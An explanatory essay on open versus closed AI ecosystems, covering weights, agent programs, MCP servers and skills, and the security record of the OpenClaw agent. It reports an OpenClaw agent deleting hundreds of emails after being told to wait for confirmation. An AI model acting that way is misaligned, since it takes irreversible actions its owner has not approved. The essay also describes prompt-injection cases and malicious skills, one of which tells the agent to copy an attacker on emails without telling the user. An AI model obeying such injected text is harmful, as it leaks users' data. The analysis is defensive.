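# Open versus closed AI ecosystems: extensibility, attack surface and whether gatekeeping reduces risk

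## Which parts of an AI system can be open or closed?

An AI product in 2026 usually combines parts from several makers. The central part is a language model, which produces text and picks the next step. A program around the model lets it use a browser, a file system or an email account. Users install add-ons in that program, often by authors they have never heard of. Each part can be open, meaning anyone may download, change and share it, or closed, meaning one company decides who may do what with it.

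The dispute over open and closed AI is largely about gates, which are checks that someone must pass before publishing to an ecosystem or using it. Supporters of closed ecosystems argue that gates keep attackers out. Supporters of open ones answer that gates also shut out useful work and outside scrutiny. People routinely mix open and closed parts, for example by running a closed model inside an open program or adding a stranger's extension to a closed assistant. The risks change with each combination, but both camps tend to treat "open AI" as a single thing.

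### The weights

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host.

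Open-weight does not mean open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a licence that excludes no person, group or purpose, and source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compared Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.2 with that definition. Its licence allowed free redistribution and derived works, but it also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, listed forbidden uses, and changed its terms when a company built Llama into a product. Meta could have fixed those problems by editing the licence, but that would not have supplied the missing training data. An outsider with only the weights can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new examples), which is enough to specialise it or remove its safeguards. Retraining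 it from the beginning or changing its basic design also requires the data.

Most "open" models are still released as weights only. Mozilla, which advocates open models, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the description of how the training data was put together that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Fuller releases do exist, such as one from a Swiss public consortium that included weights, data and training code.

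The weights matter most for risk, because whoever has them can repurpose the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that forbidding a use in the licence may do little to prevent it, citing allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

### The agent program

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions with tools. In each round, the program sends the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with an action, such as a command to run, and the program carries it out and sends the result back to the model.

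This layer depends only loosely on the one below. OpenClaw, a popular agent with open source code, works with closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and with software such as Ollama that runs open-weight models on the user's own machine. Anthropic can set terms for its own model, but it does not control the agent. In April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use their monthly plans for OpenClaw, though The Next Web (2026) reported that they could still pay for such use separately. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had already given the few lines of configuration needed to switch the agent from Claude to an open-weight model, either on a hosting service or on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

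### Extensions: plugins, MCP servers and skills

Extensions give an agent abilities that its makers did not build in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three extension formats that have mattered most, using specifications and vendors' documents.

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins came first, in 2023. A plugin's developer wrote a machine-readable list of operations, each with fixed types of input, and ran the service that carried them out. ChatGPT could call only these operations, over the internet.

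Before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take two hundred separate pieces of software. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support only the shared protocol. An MCP server is a program that offers an AI application tools (functions the model can execute), resources (data) and prompts (templates), and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) still uses these three categories. The server can run on a remote machine or on the user's own computer, where it has the user's privileges. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that implementers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution. It also says that applications "must" get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but this is not binding, because the word is in lower case and the document's conventions make only capitalised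 keywords binding. The *Specification* acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

Skills, another Anthropic format, followed in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts alongside. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) walks through one for filling in PDF forms:

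1. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill.
2. When a request seems to match, it reads the rest of SKILL.md.
3. It then opens any further files it needs, such as a separate page of instructions on forms.
4. If the task calls for a script, the agent can run it without reading the code.

The skill format requires little of an author. In *Agent Skills*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. One consequence is that Anthropic's products differ in how they handle the optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acts on that field, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

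| | ChatGPT plugin | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its code runs | The author's server | A remote server or the user's computer | A managed environment or the user's computer |
| What the user's approval covers | One conversation, listed operations only | The installation; each application decides whether to ask again | All later sessions, including later changes to the skill |
| Review before publication | Mandatory, by software and people | None required | None required by the major community marketplaces |
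| Difficulty of publishing | High: a formal specification and a running service | Medium: a working server | Low: one text file |

Plugins were the most tightly controlled of the three formats and the only one to be discontinued, when OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute their weak uptake to the programming skill they required and their limited range of functions.

The review row describes where people usually get these extensions. The formats don't rule out gatekeeping, and companies with closed assistants have imposed it on both MCP servers and skills. Anthropic reviews directory submissions both initially and afterwards, and forbids hidden or encoded instructions (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's toolkit for ChatGPT apps extends MCP (OpenAI, *Build with the Apps SDK*), and outside developers have been able to submit apps for review since December 2025 (Bloomberg,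 *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Even so, a Claude user who has the address of an MCP server can usually skip the directory and add the server as a "custom" connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed.

### Kinds of gate, and where they can stand

People can review a submission before publication, and software can scan it. Both checks suit extensions, which arrive one at a time at a store or a registry (a public catalogue from which users install them). When a developer submits an MCP server to Anthropic's directory, software scans it and by default lists it under a "Community" label. Before a server earns a "Verified" label, staff test each of its tools. Anthropic warns that even this "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools later. For an open agent program, the maintainers can review every change to the official version, but anyone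 may publish an altered copy. Open weights allow one review, by the developer before release, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for what should pass.

An open catalogue can check publishers' identities more strictly than a closed one. The official registry of the Model Context Protocol, which lists servers with both open and closed source code, requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. Anthropic requires verified contact details for its directory, but not proof of domain ownership. Identity checks don't examine the code, however, and the registry leaves scanning to others.

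Signing attaches a cryptographic mark to a file so that users can confirm who released it and that nobody has altered it since. It works for weights, programs and extensions. Docker, a software company with its own catalogue of MCP servers, combines signatures with pinning, which ties each listing to one version of the code. Updates therefore have to go through review again. A signature on a skill does not cover any code the skill downloads after installation.

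Usage monitoring and account bans require access to users' requests, which a closed model's developer has. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. A company that hosts an open-weight model could monitor its customers too, but a customer it bans can take the same weights to another host or run them privately without monitoring.

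Recall, the last resort, means withdrawing something already in use. The owner of a closed service can do this completely, as OpenAI did with plugins, but nobody can recall open weights. A registry can only delist, so copies of a delisted skill remain in other repositories and on users' machines. The MCP registry's volunteers remove malware and spam when they find them, but under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A deleted server's entry normally stays readable so that other catalogues can drop it too.

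### Attack surface and prompt injection

Security researchers call the points at which an attacker can get at a system its attack surface. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, gave the idea a formal definition, as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry and exit points, the functions through which data comes into the system or leaves it. In an agent, these would include the function that opens a web page and the one that sends an email.
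- C is the set of channels through which outsiders connect, such as a network socket or, for an agent, a chat account.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: stored data that the system reads or writes and an attacker can also reach. Examples are configuration files and the notes some agents keep between sessions.

Some of these are far more useful to an attacker than others, so a simple count would mislead. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a ratio r, its damage potential divided by the effort of gaining access to it, and measure the surface as three sums, ⟨Σr(m), Σr(c), Σr(i)⟩. Suppose a function runs with full administrator rights and scores 5 for damage. If anyone on the internet can call it, it scores 1 for effort and adds 5 to the first sum. If callers must first obtain an administrator's password, it scores 5 for effort and adds 1.

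A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever bugs exist with less effort and to greater effect, but it does not imply that there are many bugs. The measure is meant for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers, and is of little use for comparing a chatbot with an agent.

Language models add a weakness that the 2007 definition did not consider, because any text they read may work as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden sentence telling it to send the user's files to a certain address. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending the query and the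 data separately, so that data could never be treated as a command. Li and colleagues find no such separation in skills. A skill consists of instructions, so a malicious author can include harmful ones directly. MCP separates instructions from data only partly, since a tool's inputs have fixed types but its results come back as text.

### Risk to the user and risk to third parties

In this debate, "AI risk" refers to two different kinds of harm. The first is harm to the person using a tool, as when a skill copies the passwords of whoever installed it. The attacker in these cases is usually the person who wrote an extension or a web page. The second is harm to third parties, as when a user plans an attack with the help of a model, which may be working exactly as its maker intended.

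A control that protects users from malicious extensions may do nothing to stop malicious users, and vice versa. Reviewing skills protects the people who install them but does little to stop someone with bad intentions from writing their own. Banning accounts restrains that person, but everyone else remains just as exposed to malicious extensions. The two harms can also occur together, since an attacker who takes over one person's agent may use it against others.

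As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, and open-weight models are a few months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. People may be free to download an open-weight model but lack the hardware to run it. The files of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need data-centre hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who use the largest open models therefore reach them through somebody else's servers, as they do closed models.

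## Why would the features that make a tool spread also make it easier to attack?

Supporters of closed ecosystems have an argument that is older than AI agents and applies to any software that outsiders can extend:

1. People take up a tool faster when it saves them a lot of work, when they can adapt it to new jobs, and when outsiders can add to it without asking permission.
2. Such a tool has to run code or follow instructions from strangers. To do useful work, it also needs access to its users' files and accounts.
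3. An attacker can use any route that is open to a well-meaning stranger.
4. A gatekeeper who controls what people publish and install can close some of those routes.
5. A closed ecosystem is therefore safer for its users than an open one that does the same things.

The argument concerns harm to the people who use a tool, rather than harm they do to others with it.

### Generativity and its critics

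The legal scholar Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, made a version of this argument about personal computers. His word for what made them special was generativity, by which he meant a technology's capacity to produce changes that nobody planned, through the efforts of many people who don't coordinate with each other. It depends on four traits:

- Leverage is the amount of effort a technology saves, and the range of tasks on which it saves it. A sharp knife has more leverage than a blunt one, and a sharp Swiss Army knife has more still.
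- Adaptability is how readily people can put it to new uses. Writing paper can also wrap fish, but a ploughshare is not much use for anything except ploughing.
- Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to use and adapt it. Pencils score well and aeroplanes badly.
- Accessibility is how easily people can get hold of the technology and learn what they need to control it. High prices, regulation and secrecy all reduce it.

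The personal computer did well on all four, largely because it could run software from anyone. This was true even of computers running Microsoft Windows, whose source code was closed. Zittrain thought the closed code mattered much less than outsiders' ability to write and distribute Windows programs without Microsoft's approval.

The same freedom made the machines vulnerable. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by guessing passwords and exploiting a known flaw. It reached between 1,000 and 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. Such a worm could not have spread through CompuServe, a commercial network of the time, because customers' machines exchanged only data with the company's computers and ran no software from them.

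Zittrain also describes how callers in the early 1970s discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the exact tone that controlled AT&T's long-distance lines, which let them make free calls. AT&T responded by moving its control signals out of the voice channel. The internet could not copy that solution without losing much of its value, because people used it to send each other programs as well as data. Agents face the same difficulty with prompt injection because their instructions and data also share one channel.

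There were few serious attacks in the decade after the Morris worm. Zittrain attributed this to restraint among hackers, more professional administrators, dial-up connections that exposed home computers for only part of the day, and the lack of profit in writing viruses. By 2006 most of these protections were disappearing. He predicted that consumers would tire of the attacks and turn to "information appliances", devices such as the TiVo video recorder that run only what their maker allows, or to computers that block unapproved software. He thought this would be a loss, since buyers tend to undervalue inventions that don't exist yet. One alternative he proposed was a computer with a "safe" mode for trusted programs and an "experimental" mode for everything else.

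In *Dr. Generative*, a review of Zittrain's later book, Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) accepted his explanation of why open systems flourish but thought he distinguished open from closed systems too neatly. They argued that no system is generative at every level, for every user, forever, and that a restriction in one place can increase freedom elsewhere. For example, fixed circuit boards made computers cheap and usable enough for many more people to experiment with software.

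The iPhone, Zittrain's main example of a locked-down device, illustrates Grimmelmann and Ohm's point. When it went on sale in June 2007, outsiders had no way to install programs on it. Apple opened it to outside developers just over a year later, and by January 2010 users had downloaded three billion apps, though only ones that Apple had approved. Grimmelmann and Ohm also distinguish a maker's control over a device from the device's inflexibility. A computer that updates itself automatically is partly under its maker's control but can still run almost anything, while many satellite-navigation units can't be modified at all and never contact their makers.

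This complicates the argument for closed ecosystems. A gatekeeper can control updates but not extensions, or extensions but not the model, and each choice blocks different attacks.

### OpenClaw's growth and design

The agent OpenClaw is a good test case because it grew very fast with very little gatekeeping. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, and Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

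People usually measure OpenClaw's growth by its stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest rather than use. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported 85,000 stars at the end of January, and OpenClaw's announcement of its new name reported more than 100,000, with two million visitors in one week. The count had reached 247,000 by 2 March. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 337,000 stars on 26 March, and more than 37,200 published skills on ClawHub, the project's registry. By then Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project.

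All Things Open's *OpenClaw*, an article on a site for open source developers, attributes this success to the program's design rather than to the AI models it uses. None of the main design choices was new, but earlier agents had not combined them so well. Each choice also made the program easier to attack.

OpenClaw runs on hardware its owner chooses and stores conversations, memory and settings there as plain text files. Owners can read these files in any editor, back them up or delete them, which appealed to developers tired of handing their data to AI companies, but an intruder can read them just as easily. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian magazine's chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, mentions data-stealing malware that targets the agents themselves. The agent also runs commands on that machine, so an attacker who controls the agent may reach files unrelated to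 OpenClaw.

People instruct the agent through a chat app they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, so they have no new interface to learn. But strangers can send messages through those apps too. In one of Palo Alto Networks' scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in a "Good morning" message that people forward to each other. Encryption does not prevent this, because the agent has to read the decrypted text.

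Owners can choose their own model, so they aren't tied to one AI company and can even work offline. But they can also put a weak model in charge of a powerful agent. OpenClaw recommends strong models and calls prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. Owners who choose a commercial model usually keep an access key for it on the machine, which gives attackers something valuable to steal.

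Skills turned early curiosity into daily use, according to All Things Open. A user can write one, install someone else's, or describe a task and have the agent write the skill. Publishing a malicious skill was about as easy as publishing a useful one, and attackers soon began publishing them. Once installed, a skill ran with all the agent's privileges and could write to its memory.

OpenClaw fits Zittrain's account less well on ease of mastery. Willison found its growth more remarkable because it was awkward to set up, and one of its maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. People put up with the difficulty because the agent could do so much for them. That suggests leverage and adaptability mattered more to its spread than simplicity, and an agent gets most of its leverage from access to its owner's accounts.

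### Ambient authority and the lethal trifecta

On most desktop computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. The program does not have to specify which permission it is using, so any action can use all of them. A calculator with access to its user's documents is rarely a problem, because nobody else can tell it what to do. But an agent reads text from many people, and its model may treat any of that text as a request.

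The result is an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer had permission to write to the billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

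An agent can make the same mistake with an email. McKerchar, who runs information security at the security company Sophos, gives an example in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*. A message asks the agent to reply with the contents of the recipient's password manager attached, which the agent may be able to open even though the sender can't. McKerchar concludes that anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions. Multi-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the agent is already logged in.

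That is a little too strong, because a good model may well refuse such a crude request, and an owner can restrict who is allowed to message the agent. But a list of approved senders doesn't protect against a hostile web page, or a message that an approved sender forwards without noticing what is in it.

Simon Willison named the most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, as Palo Alto Networks recounts. An agent has it if it combines:

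- access to private data, such as passwords or business documents;
- exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or messages from strangers;
- a way to communicate with the outside world, such as sending email.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three: private data to take, untrusted content to carry instructions to the agent, and outside communication to send the data out. The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent that reads hostile messages and can delete files may do serious damage without sending anything out.

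Palo Alto Networks adds persistent memory as a fourth ability. An attacker could plant instructions in several harmless-looking pieces, which the agent stores and combines days later. OpenClaw made this easier by storing text from web pages, skills and its owner in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its examples are scenarios rather than attacks it had observed, but the weakness they describe does follow from OpenClaw's design.

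It would be hard to remove the trifecta and still have the assistant people wanted. All Things Open describes a developer whose agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while he slept. The agent had to read messages from people whose interests were opposed to its owner's and answer them without supervision. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the basic tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

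Broad access can also cause harm without an attacker. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an OpenClaw agent delete hundreds of her emails after she had told it to wait for confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Closed software can have the same problems. A closed assistant that can read its user's email, browse the web and send messages also has the trifecta. Its operator can watch for attacks across all its customers and change the rules for everyone at once, but still has to deal with prompt injection.

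### Exposed installations and the one-click flaw

OpenClaw's gateway connects the model to the tools and chat apps, and it is supposed to accept commands only from the owner. Soon after the program became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln examined a few dozen gateways that he could reach over the internet and found that eight had no protection.

Xakep traces this to a default setting. The gateway automatically trusted any connection from its own computer. If the owner put a misconfigured reverse proxy (a program that receives internet traffic and passes it on) in front of the gateway, every visitor appeared to be local. Strangers could then read conversations, copy access keys and run commands. On one server, O'Reilly found everything a stranger would have needed to link a phone to the owner's account on Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

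The number of OpenClaw installations that outsiders could find rose quickly. According to TechTarget, the security company Bitsight found 679 on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 by 8 February. Chen and colleagues cite a later count of more than 135,000 from another company, SecurityScorecard, though the two companies may have searched in different ways. The counts don't show how many installations were broken into, and O'Reilly's small sample suggests that many had at least some protection. Neither company's figures come with a total number of installations, so we can't tell whether owners became more or less careless as OpenClaw spread.

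CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that The Hacker News (2026) reported with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, let an attacker take over an OpenClaw gateway if its owner clicked a malicious link. OpenClaw's control page, which owners open in a browser, read a gateway address from the link, connected to that address without checking it, and sent the owner's stored access token. The attacker could then use the token to log in to the real gateway, loosen its restrictions and run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that this worked even on gateways set to accept only local connections, because the victim's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in a version released on 30 January.

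TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes another vulnerability, which researchers at the security company Oasis found a few weeks later. A malicious website could use a visitor's browser to guess the gateway's password repeatedly until it succeeded. The researchers stressed that the attack needed no plugin, marketplace or extension. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours of hearing about the flaw.

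### The odds of installing a malicious skill

Extensions carry a separate risk, which grows with the number that a person installs. Suppose that a share p of the skills in a registry is malicious, and that a user picks k of them at random. Each skill is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^k. The chance of getting at least one malicious skill is therefore:

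1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, someone who installs 20 has about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, and would have to install 433 before the chance passed 50%. If 12% are malicious, installing five brings the chance to about 47%. The risk of using an open registry therefore depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious, which is difficult to measure.

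Real users don't choose at random. They search, look at rankings and follow recommendations, so the malicious share of installs can be very different from the malicious share of listings. If 12% of listings were malicious but attracted only 1% of installs, because most people stick to well-known skills, the chance that someone who installs five skills gets at least one malicious one would fall from 47% to about 5%. The share of installs could just as easily be higher than the share of listings. If attackers copy the names of popular skills or inflate their download counts, a tiny share of listings might account for 2% of installs, and a user with 20 skills would face a 33% chance.

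The formula also assumes that each choice is independent, but Chen and colleagues found that risk in the OpenClaw ecosystem was concentrated rather than random. Suppose the malicious 12% are all in one-fifth of the registry's categories, where they make up 60% of listings, and each user installs skills from only one category. After five installs, a fifth of users would be almost certain to have a malicious skill and everyone else would have none. About 20% of users would be affected, rather than 47%.

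There is little evidence on how users find bad skills. Chen and colleagues collected 1,884 instances of promotion in public channels, but could link only 46 to a particular skill with high confidence.

Skills that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. An agent with one skill for reading and answering email and another for retrieving passwords can leak passwords to anyone who sends it a persuasive enough email. McKerchar points out that a skill for the password manager 1Password already exists. A reviewer who examines skills one at a time has no reason to reject either half of a dangerous pair, and twenty skills make 190 possible pairs. The risk would therefore remain even in a registry with no malicious listings, or in a closed assistant whose company has carefully reviewed every connector.

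### Which of these risks come with extensibility?

A useful test is to ask what users would lose if the developers removed the weakness. Users would have lost almost nothing if the developers had removed the worst early flaws in OpenClaw, which a closed program with the same code would also have had. The gateway could have required a password for local connections, checked addresses before sending tokens and limited password guesses without breaking any skills.

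Haste explains these flaws better than openness does. Xakep reports that Steinberger admits he built the program in weeks through "vibe coding", in which a person lets an AI model write most of the code, and did little testing. Later reviews were less alarming. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) says that Trail of Bits, a firm that audits software, confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and that the developers had fixed every one they could act on. Some arose because permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. Such mistakes are probably more likely in a program where many parts pass work to each other, but that design does not make them inevitable.

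Running software on one's own machine creates a more lasting risk, because each copy has to be updated separately. When a closed service has a flaw, its operator can fix it for everyone on the same day. OpenClaw's developers could publish a fix quickly, but each owner's installation remained vulnerable until it was updated. Zittrain points to the same problem in 1988, when administrators were slow to install fixes for flaws they already knew about. Automatic updates would shorten the delay, and a device can accept them and still run whatever its owner likes, as Grimmelmann and Ohm's comparison of computers with navigation units shows.

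Access to files and accounts is a harder problem, because restricting it removes some of what people want from an agent. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, reduced the problem. According to TechSpot, it keeps secrets out of the chat history and the model's input, and one-time approvals expire if an automated task changes its behaviour. Sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the computer, was still off by default.

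Even after all the repairs, letting strangers influence an agent that has real powers remains risky. McKerchar doubts that even experienced organisations could configure OpenClaw to limit the danger of compromise and still get much use out of it. O'Reilly, who found the exposed gateways and later became OpenClaw's security adviser, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that no set-up was perfectly secure and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his own business.

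The permissive licence gave attackers very little. They gained much more from unreviewed skills and the agent's wide permissions, and a closed agent could have both. All Things Open therefore goes too far in claiming that the features which earned developers' trust, including the licence and the plain text files, were the same ones that created the most serious vulnerabilities. These weaknesses justify controlling what reaches the agent and what it is allowed to access, but they provide little reason to keep the source code secret.

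### Do attackers simply follow popularity?

Even if the points above are right, attackers may have gone after OpenClaw because it was famous. One of Zittrain's own examples gives this some support. The Sasser worm, which infected more than half a million computers in three days in 2004, spread on Windows, which had closed source code and a huge number of users. Zittrain replied, correctly, that any computer flexible enough to run a stranger's program can be compromised, whoever makes it, but this doesn't explain why criminals choose one system over another. McKerchar observes that scammers turn up whenever a new technology gets widespread attention, offering improved versions and ways to get rich quickly.

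Popular tools also attract more security researchers, which inflates the number of reported problems. By 18 March 2026, Chen and colleagues had gathered 83 incident reports and 91 formal vulnerability disclosures about OpenClaw. An obscure agent with the same design might have had none because nobody had looked.

Popularity, however, makes a target more rewarding, while openness affects how much work an attack takes. If a closed agent and an open one had equally many users, scammers would presumably target both groups with phishing messages and fake download pages. But only an unreviewed registry would let them publish a malicious skill in the official catalogue a few minutes after writing it. So popularity may explain much of the volume of attacks on OpenClaw, but not the form that some of them took.

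The two explanations are also hard to separate because OpenClaw's openness was one of the reasons it became popular. A version with strict gatekeeping might have suffered fewer attacks only because fewer people would have wanted it. That would be a success if the aim is to reduce the total number of victims, but each remaining user might be no safer. A fair test would compare the risk per user in open and closed agents of similar size and with similar access, and OpenClaw's history alone doesn't provide that comparison.

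OpenClaw has also not clearly confirmed Zittrain's prediction that insecurity would drive people towards locked-down products. Some institutions did react that way. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff in March 2026 not to install OpenClaw on office devices, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that thousands had attended a training session on it the month before, run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Individual enthusiasts seemed less worried, and the project gained about 90,000 stars in the weeks after the worst flaws became public. By the time version 2.0 appeared, most people had, in TechSpot's view, moved on to agents inside apps they already paid for. Fear of attack may have contributed, but convenience would explain the move just as well.

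## How common are malicious extensions in an open registry?

Published figures for the malicious share of a skill registry range from 0.16% to almost half, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some counted only skills that misbehaved in a test, while others counted every skill that a scanner flagged. The registries were also growing so fast that a count could be out of date within weeks.

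### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026 ClawHub had fewer than 3,000 skills. Publishers had to log in with a GitHub account but could publish skills without waiting for review (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Context Matters*, 2026). Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

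The skills looked professional and promised things OpenClaw's early users wanted. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line program to catch people who mistyped it. The trap was usually a "Prerequisites" section in the documentation, which said the skill would not work until the user installed another program.

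On Windows, the instructions linked to a password-protected archive and gave the password. The archive contained a program that recorded keystrokes, and the password kept antivirus software from scanning it. On a Mac, the instructions sent the user to a web page to copy an installation script. The script displayed a harmless-looking address while it fetched a second script from the attackers' server, and the second script downloaded Atomic Stealer. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

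The attack didn't require a flaw in OpenClaw. It worked if a person, or an agent acting on their behalf, followed the instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a phishing email in which a fake IT department tells staff to install an urgent update.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two did search Polymarket, but one line among hundreds of working ones gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Another was disguised as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, where owners keep their access keys, to an outside address.

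By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 listings. Antiy, a Chinese security company whose count Guo and colleagues cite, found 1,184 malicious skills.

Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, but other companies also found malicious skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills that spread Atomic Stealer, and that Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks to be malicious.

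Koi's first audit covered the whole registry on one date, so its 12% rate is easy to interpret. The later figure of 824 malicious skills out of 10,700, or 7.7%, is less reliable because the 824 is a running total that probably includes skills ClawHub had already deleted, while the 10,700 covers only the skills then on offer. Such figures also change as people repeat them. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, gives "over 800" as roughly 20% of ClawHub, which would imply a registry of only about 4,000 skills.

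### Skills that researchers caught misbehaving

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, set a much stricter standard. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub. ClawHub was not part of their study. They narrowed the collection down in three steps:

1. Software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or downloading a program and running it. It flagged 4,287 skills.
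2. The researchers ran each of these several times in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. This produced at least one warning sign for 762 skills.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 separately. They counted a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least probably so.

That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. One contained instructions for the agent to copy an attacker on outgoing emails and not mention this to the user. The sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

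The true rate was higher, because the tests stopped after 60 seconds and some attacks take longer to start. Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed as malicious. About 2% of these were attacks that took several sessions to unfold. If the same share holds for the rest, there were about 80 more malicious skills, and the rate rises to 0.24%. A further 93% contained "dormant triggers", meaning code that runs only under a condition the test never met. If all of these hid attacks, the rate would be about 4%. But many harmless programs contain such code, and the researchers did not show that these triggers were harmful, so 4% is an extreme case rather than an estimate.

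In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to ClawHub. Their software translates a skill's written instructions into simple program-like steps to follow data from the instructions into the scripts and out to the internet. It flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills in a snapshot from 20 April 2026. After running these in a sandbox and reviewing the results by hand, the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the snapshot.

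Even a skill confirmed as malicious may not have been written by a criminal. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a near-perfect copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's presentation to an outside server. Zhao and colleagues describe what looks like the same skill and give its source as a GitHub repository called "promptinject-agent-skills". Somebody may well have written it to demonstrate the attack, but it would still have uploaded the presentations of people who installed and used it.

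### A few prolific publishers

In every one of these counts, one or two publishers account for most of the malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues attributed 85 of their 157 to a single actor, who had filled in the same template with 85 different brand names. Two accounts had published 552 of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Leaving out the biggest sources changes the rates dramatically:

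| Count | All malicious skills | Without the largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Koi: ClawHub, February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | 6 of 2,522 (0.24%) |
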